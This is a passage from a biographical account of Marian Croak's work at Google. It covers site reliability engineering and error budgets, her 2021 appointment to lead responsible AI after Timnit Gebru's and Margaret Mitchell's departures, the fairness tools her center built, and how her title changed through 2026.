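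These talks show that Croak was a senior representative of the project, and her title implies responsibility for its strategy. They don't show whether the idea was hers. She had been at Google for less than a year when Pichai announced the project, and the published accounts don't credit her with any specific technical decision. Lin described the network's design in detail, and Azad ran the work in India.

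It is also unclear how much of the project she oversaw. She still held the access post in November 2016, when Google had connected fewer than 100 stations, but she was working on site reliability by the time the USPTO interviewed her during the Covid-19 pandemic. She may have changed jobs before or after the 400th station opened in June 2018, so it is safer to credit her with leading the early stage than with the final number of stations.

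### Site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, took charge of a team of seven that kept the company's services running. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject, he defines SRE as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team".

Companies had usually given this work to system administrators, who did much of it by hand. As a service grew, the company had to hire more of them. Google instead hired people who could write software to do the repetitive work, and limited manual tasks and emergency duty to half of their time. If a team exceeded the limit, Google could hand some of the work back to the product's developers.

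SRE also tries to settle a conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and operations staff, who want to avoid breakdowns. The conflict is hard to avoid because changes to a running system cause about 70% of outages, by Google's estimate. Its solution has two parts:

- A **reliability target** is the share of the time that a service should work, or the share of users' requests that it should answer successfully.
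- An **error budget** is the amount of failure that the target allows, or 100% minus the target.

For example, 30 days contain 43,200 minutes. A target of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of downtime. The budget shrinks by a factor of ten with each additional nine:

| Reliability target | Error budget | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
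| 99.9% | 0.1% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4.32 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 26 seconds | 10 |

If a faulty release takes a service down for 30 minutes, the outage uses 69% of the month's budget under a 99.9% target, and developers can continue releasing features with more care. Under a 99.99% target, the same outage uses almost seven times the budget, so releases normally stop while engineers make the service more reliable. Google usually sets its budgets by the quarter, and it prefers to count failed requests rather than minutes of downtime because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once.

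A target of 100% would leave no room for change, and most users wouldn't notice the benefit. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, puts the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Someone whose connection fails once in a thousand attempts is unlikely to notice whether a website fails once in ten thousand or once in a hundred thousand.

The chapter's examples include YouTube and advertising, two areas that Croak later took over. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower availability target than its products for businesses, because YouTube was changing quickly and new features mattered more than reliability. In advertising, Google can estimate the value of reliability directly. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in another $900, so the improvement is worth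 making only if it costs less than that.

Croak's third area, corporate engineering, covers the systems that Google's own employees use. NCWIT and the National Inventors Hall of Fame both list the three areas, but neither gives her teams' size or targets, or any change in reliability under her. Google had developed the main methods of SRE before she took the job, and it decided on YouTube's target eight years before she joined the company. She managed reliability for some of the world's most heavily used services, but there is no public basis for crediting her with a particular improvement.

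Croak told the USPTO that the job was "similar to what I did in the past", because she again had large engineering teams improving the performance of systems that people relied on. At AT&T she had moved traffic around an overloaded phone network, and SRE teams also have to plan for sudden demand. Counting failed requests, like her patent on monitoring calls as far as the customer's end, is an attempt to measure the service that people receive. The error budget is less like traditional telephone engineering, which tried to prevent outages and had no formal allowance for them in exchange for faster releases. Croak didn't discuss error budgets in the interview, so her comparison is best taken as referring to the general tasks.

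### The Black leadership group

While she worked on reliability, Croak led the group representing about 4,000 Black Google employees. She told the USPTO that a company as powerful as Google could also help people outside it, who faced the same inequities with less protection.

Her group may have been the Black Leadership Advisory Group mentioned in Google's *Insight #3 — Racial Equity*, part of a 2021 company report. Google drew on that group's advice when it made commitments on hiring, leadership accountability, community investment and new products, and when it set up an office to manage its equity programmes. Croak discussed the company's approach in a video for the report, but Google doesn't identify her there as the group's leader or say which commitments she influenced.

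## The 2021 responsible AI appointment and what followed

Croak was still working on site reliability in December 2020, when Google parted ways with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was best known for showing that facial recognition systems identify white people more accurately than Black people. Eleven weeks after Gebru left, Google put Croak in charge of the team.

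### Gebru's departure

Gebru had been working on a paper about large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. According to VentureBeat, the paper criticised such models for harming marginalised communities and for leading people to mistake them for real progress in understanding language. Google was building these models, and its managers told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's researchers. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues, advising them to stop taking part in the company's collection of diversity data.

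Google ended Gebru's employment immediately. She says it fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She had offered to negotiate a departure date and Google chose one without her, so "fired" seems the better description.

Croak became involved within days. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, report that she moderated a meeting of researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group, with Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, and Megan Kacholia, the vice president who had dismissed Gebru.

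About two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands. They wanted new policies and new leadership, including Kacholia's removal from their chain of command, and they wanted Google to offer Gebru her job back. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter accusing the company of "unprecedented research censorship", and members of Congress sent questions to Sundar Pichai. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network while it investigated her.

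Bloomberg broke the news of Croak's appointment late on 17 February 2021, and Google confirmed it the next day.

### What Google put under her

Croak's formal title was Lead for the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise. The center belonged to Google Research, and she reported to Dean. Google confirmed that she would manage ten teams, according to The Business Standard's *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest*. Between them, The Business Standard and Grant and Bass identify eight areas of work:

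- Ethical AI, the team that Gebru and Mitchell had led
- fairness in machine learning
- computer vision
- natural language processing
- engineering of fairness products
- accessibility
- social good
- fairness in health algorithms

These may not match the ten teams one for one. Tulsee Doshi, the center's head of product, later told Tech Brew (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022) that it had started as "five or six" teams, so perhaps she was counting larger groups. Google's announcement said that Croak had "created" the center. That fairly describes the new organisation, but many of its researchers had been doing this work before she arrived.

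After the reorganisation, Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, which met one of their demands. But it left Dean in place, and as Tech Brew (2021) pointed out, his decisions had set off the dispute.

### Her stated aims

Google published an interview with Croak, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), on the day of the announcement. She said that any technology should have a positive impact on society, and linked this view to her doctoral work on bias and altruism. She wanted to bring pure and applied research together. Researchers and applied engineers would design frameworks, software and best practices so that Google could show its systems behaved responsibly, and the company would share the research with outsiders. VentureBeat reported that the center would also assess AI systems that Google was designing or already using, and work with the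 product divisions to reduce harm.

Croak described the field as divided, asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Reasonable definitions of fairness can be incompatible, and more data can't settle which is right. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay a loan. If the lender could identify those people perfectly and lent only to them, everyone who would repay would get a loan, but the approval rates would be 50% and 20%. To make the rates equal, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't.

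Croak said the conflict could be "polarizing" and that she wanted people to talk in a "more diplomatic way". She cited as a precedent her work on VoIP at AT&T, where she had brought together fast-working internet specialists and methodical telephone engineers. After what she called "huge conflicts", the two groups built something that worked.

The comparison is limited because AT&T's engineers disagreed about how to carry phone calls and could test whether a call got through. Gebru's supporters objected to Google's control over what its researchers published and to its treatment of a Black colleague, and agreeing on a definition of fairness would not have resolved either complaint. Croak spoke of conflict in "the field", but the researchers were complaining about their employer. VentureBeat noted that Google's post and video didn't mention Gebru or Mitchell, and that Croak talked about self-driving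 cars and medical diagnosis but not about large language models, the subject of Gebru's paper.

### The objections

Several members of the Ethical AI team told VentureBeat they had learned of their new leader from Bloomberg's report. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, called the appointment "a betrayal" and said it had happened behind the team's back and didn't address the team's demands.

Gebru's criticism was more personal. She called Croak a "highly accomplished trailblazing scientist" whom she had admired and confided in, and said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that she accused Google on Twitter of trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another". Outsiders can't establish Google's motives, but the company had other grounds for choosing Croak, who had run far larger engineering organisations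 and had already been mediating between staff and management.

Croak told employees at a meeting on 18 February that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate. She didn't say publicly whether Google had been wrong. Google said it created the new center to make sure it developed AI responsibly, which doesn't explain the timing. Grant and Bass described the change as an attempt to stabilise the teams after months of turmoil.

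### Mitchell, Bengio and the plan to double the staff

The day after confirming Croak's appointment, Google fired Mitchell. The team Croak was trying to win over had now lost both its leaders. Mitchell had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. It had begun its investigation before Croak took over, and there is no evidence that Croak had a part in the decision.

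In April 2021 Samy Bengio, a research director who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, announced his resignation. He had publicly supported Gebru, and the reorganisation had moved the Ethical AI team from him to Croak. His farewell note didn't mention the dispute, so it is uncertain how much either influenced him.

On 11 May 2021, at an event held by The Wall Street Journal, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to about 200 people over the following years. She gave a commercial reason for the work: "It severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way." This was a sensible argument to make inside a company because it doesn't depend on executives sharing her values, but it is weaker for harms that customers never discover or that affect non-customers. Google's reputation among researchers was already suffering. Tech Brew reported that Black in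 AI (which Gebru had founded), Queer in AI and Widening NLP had said the day before that they would end their sponsorship deals with the company.

It is hard to tell whether Google met the target. A year later, it gave Tech Brew few details, and Croak said only that "we're continuing to grow our teams". A Google article from March 2022 gives a figure of more than 200 people, but this includes a second team that Croak didn't lead. In February 2022, Hanna left for the research institute that Gebru had founded, as did Dylan Baker, an engineer on the Ethical AI team.

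### The surveillance patents

Critics of the appointment also objected to Croak's patents on surveillance technology. It isn't clear which patents they meant, but one filing by Croak and Eslambolchi, which covers tapping VoIP calls for law enforcement, plainly fits the description.

Wiretapping is harder on a VoIP network because the speech bypasses the call controller and travels directly between gateways. In the design that Croak and Eslambolchi describe, the gateways copy the set-up messages and the speech and send the copies to a surveillance server while the call continues. A separate media server can also join the call "unobtrusively" as a third party and pass the conversation on.

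The server is named after the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires American phone companies to make their networks capable of lawful wiretaps. Regulators extended the law to many VoIP services in 2005. AT&T therefore needed some such system, and the filing is poor evidence that Croak favoured surveillance beyond what the law demanded, although the law did not require carriers to patent their systems. The criticism was also somewhat relevant to her new job, since Google's 2018 AI Principles at the time ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Croak doesn't appear to have answered the criticism in public.

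### The center's work in 2022 and 2023

By March 2022 the center had become the Center for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Croak shared responsibility for Google's AI Principles with Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team. In an interview with Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, they said that Croak's team did the scientific research and built software tools, while Gennai's set policies, ran the governance process and carried out ethical assessments. Croak defined responsible AI as "the technical realization of our AI Principles", which meant measuring how systems performed on fairness, transparency, interpretability, robustness and privacy, and fixing any gaps.

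Gennai gave an example of how the teams worked together. Researchers at Google Translate had made a dataset for studying gender bias. Her reviewers checked it against the AI Principles and recommended a data card, a standard document describing how a dataset's makers created and tested it. Mahima Pushkarna, a designer on Croak's team, then helped the researchers produce one. The review in this case added documentation to a project, so the example shows little about how the teams handled a product that Google badly wanted to launch.

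Data cards extended Google's earlier work on model cards, which do the same for AI models. Mitchell and Gebru, two researchers whom Google had pushed out, helped invent model cards, so the center was building on their work. Croak (2023) mentions the earlier work in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* but does not name the two researchers.

The dozens of projects described in her review include the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a set of ten shades that Google released with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. Developers can use the scale to sort test photographs by skin tone and measure errors for each shade, which can reveal failures that an average hides. For example, if a face detector misses 2% of 900 light-skinned faces and 20% of 100 dark-skinned ones, its overall error rate is only 3.8%. A scale with too few dark shades could hide failures in the same way, by grouping very different skin tones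 together.

Another project was a software library for Counterfactual Logit Pairing. It addresses a fault in classifiers, such as the ones that flag toxic comments, whose verdict can change when a writer mentions a different identity. Croak's example is a pair of sentences, "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian", that should get the same rating but may not. The method works during training:

1. The software takes a sentence and makes a copy with the identity term changed or removed.
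2. The model gives each version a raw score, called a logit, which it would normally convert into a probability.
3. The software adds a penalty to the model's training loss in proportion to the gap between the two scores: total loss = ordinary loss + λ × |score 1 − score 2|.
4. Training reduces the total loss, so the model learns to score both versions alike.

If the scores were −3 and 0.5, the model would put the chance of toxicity at about 5% for the first sentence and 62% for the second, and the penalty would be 3.5λ. Developers choose λ, and a higher value makes the scores more equal but can reduce accuracy. A model that gave both sentences the same high score would also avoid the penalty, so the ordinary loss is needed to keep the ratings correct. Google researchers had published the method by 2019, before Croak took charge. In 2022, her organisation added a library that outside developers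 could use.

Croak also reported that a related technique had reduced "unexpected shocking" results in Google Search by 30%, especially for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. This is the review's clearest example of research changing a major product, though she doesn't say how common such results had been. Her acknowledgements credit the whole organisation for the work, and they are a better guide to who did it than her byline.

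At a Google AI event in November 2022, Croak spoke about toxicity, bias, deepfakes and misinformation. She said she didn't want the AI Principles to be "just words on paper" and hoped to see responsible AI "baked into the system", according to Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsbile AI*. She also said the principles put users and safety above the company's typical business considerations. Two months later, Croak and Gennai (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI* that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products". If that were always true, safety and business would never conflict, and the claim about priorities wouldn't matter. Neither statement includes an example of Google giving up a profitable product.

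Croak's standing in the company was high at this point. She signed *Why we focus on AI*, a statement of Google's position. The other signatories were Pichai, Dean, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, who ran the company's work on technology and society.

### The 2024 move to Google DeepMind

Google reorganised its AI research twice in the next fifteen months. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a large group in Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research. Google placed Google Research under Manyika, and Dean became chief scientist.

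The second change, which affected Croak's work directly, came in April 2024. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams, probably including Gennai's, to its Trust and Safety division. Google Research kept three areas: computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society.

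Pichai didn't mention Croak, but her next known title suggests that she stayed in Google Research in a different job. In spring 2025 she and William Isaac edited an AI issue of the National Academy of Engineering's *The Bridge* (2025). It lists Isaac as head of responsible research at Google DeepMind and Croak as vice president of "Society-Centered AI and Foundational ML" at Google. Both halves of her title correspond to areas that Google Research had kept. Sinha and Matias (2023) explained in *Emerging practices for Society-Centered AI* that Google used the first term for directing AI at problems such as climate change and health care.

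Google also changed who spoke for it on responsible AI. Croak and Gennai presented its progress report on the AI Principles in January 2023. Richardson and King (2026), the vice presidents for Trust and Safety and for responsibility at Google DeepMind, introduced the latest report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Croak therefore probably gave up most of the teams she took over in 2021 and gained responsibility for basic research in machine learning.

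### Her present title

Pages from 2026 differ on Croak's current role. Basilio (2026), in *Honoring the art of the possible this International Women's Day*, gives Google's own description. Stokel-Walker (2026), who profiled her for TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, uses her title from before the 2024 move.

| Date | Source | Title or role |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Croak | VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology |
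| Spring 2025 | National Academy of Engineering | VP, Society-Centered AI and Foundational ML |
| 8 March 2026 | Basilio | Leads work in "Human Centered AI and Machine Learning" |
| 2026, exact date unknown | NCWIT, profile | VP, Human Centered AI and Foundational ML |
| 2026, exact date unknown | NCWIT, award announcement | VP, Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology |
| After 24 April 2026 | US Black Engineer | VP of engineering; leads the responsible AI center |
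| 27 August 2026 | Stokel-Walker | VP, Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology |

Croak's best-supported title is "Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML". It matches Google's description from March 2026 and resembles her title from 2025. Writers could easily have copied the older title from Google's website, where it has appeared for years, but nobody could have taken "Foundational ML" from an old biography. The main contrary evidence is TIME's profile, which is the most recent source and quotes Croak. Google may have renamed her job again, but TIME also says she has worked in technology for 46 years, which is two years too many.

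### Her views in 2025 and 2026

Croak and Isaac's introduction to *The Bridge* is cautious. They call for transparency and for AI that reflects human values, and end mostly with questions, such as how to govern AI without holding back innovation. Isaac wrote one of the issue's articles, on evaluating AI systems, with Mitchell and seven others. Croak thus co-edited an issue that published Mitchell four years after Google fired her. Guest editors of *The Bridge* help choose its authors, though the invitation may have come from Isaac.

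Croak said in TIME that developers compare models mainly by technical benchmarks and speed, and that she would like to add "the human dimension": how users feel about a model, how well it understands different cultures and whether its value lasts. According to Stokel-Walker, research on these measures already feeds into Google's models, and she wants the whole industry to adopt them. TIME discloses that it has a technology partnership with Google.

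User sentiment is the easiest of these measures to collect but the riskiest to rely on, because people often prefer answers that flatter them. Lasting value would be a better test, but measuring it takes longer than the few months that now separate one model from the next.

She also said that AI should "not default to automation" but act as an assistant that people work with. She had made a similar point in November 2022, when she described research to give users more control so that they would collaborate with AI systems instead of letting the systems take over. Since then, Google and its competitors have built agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so her preference now conflicts with much of what the industry sells.
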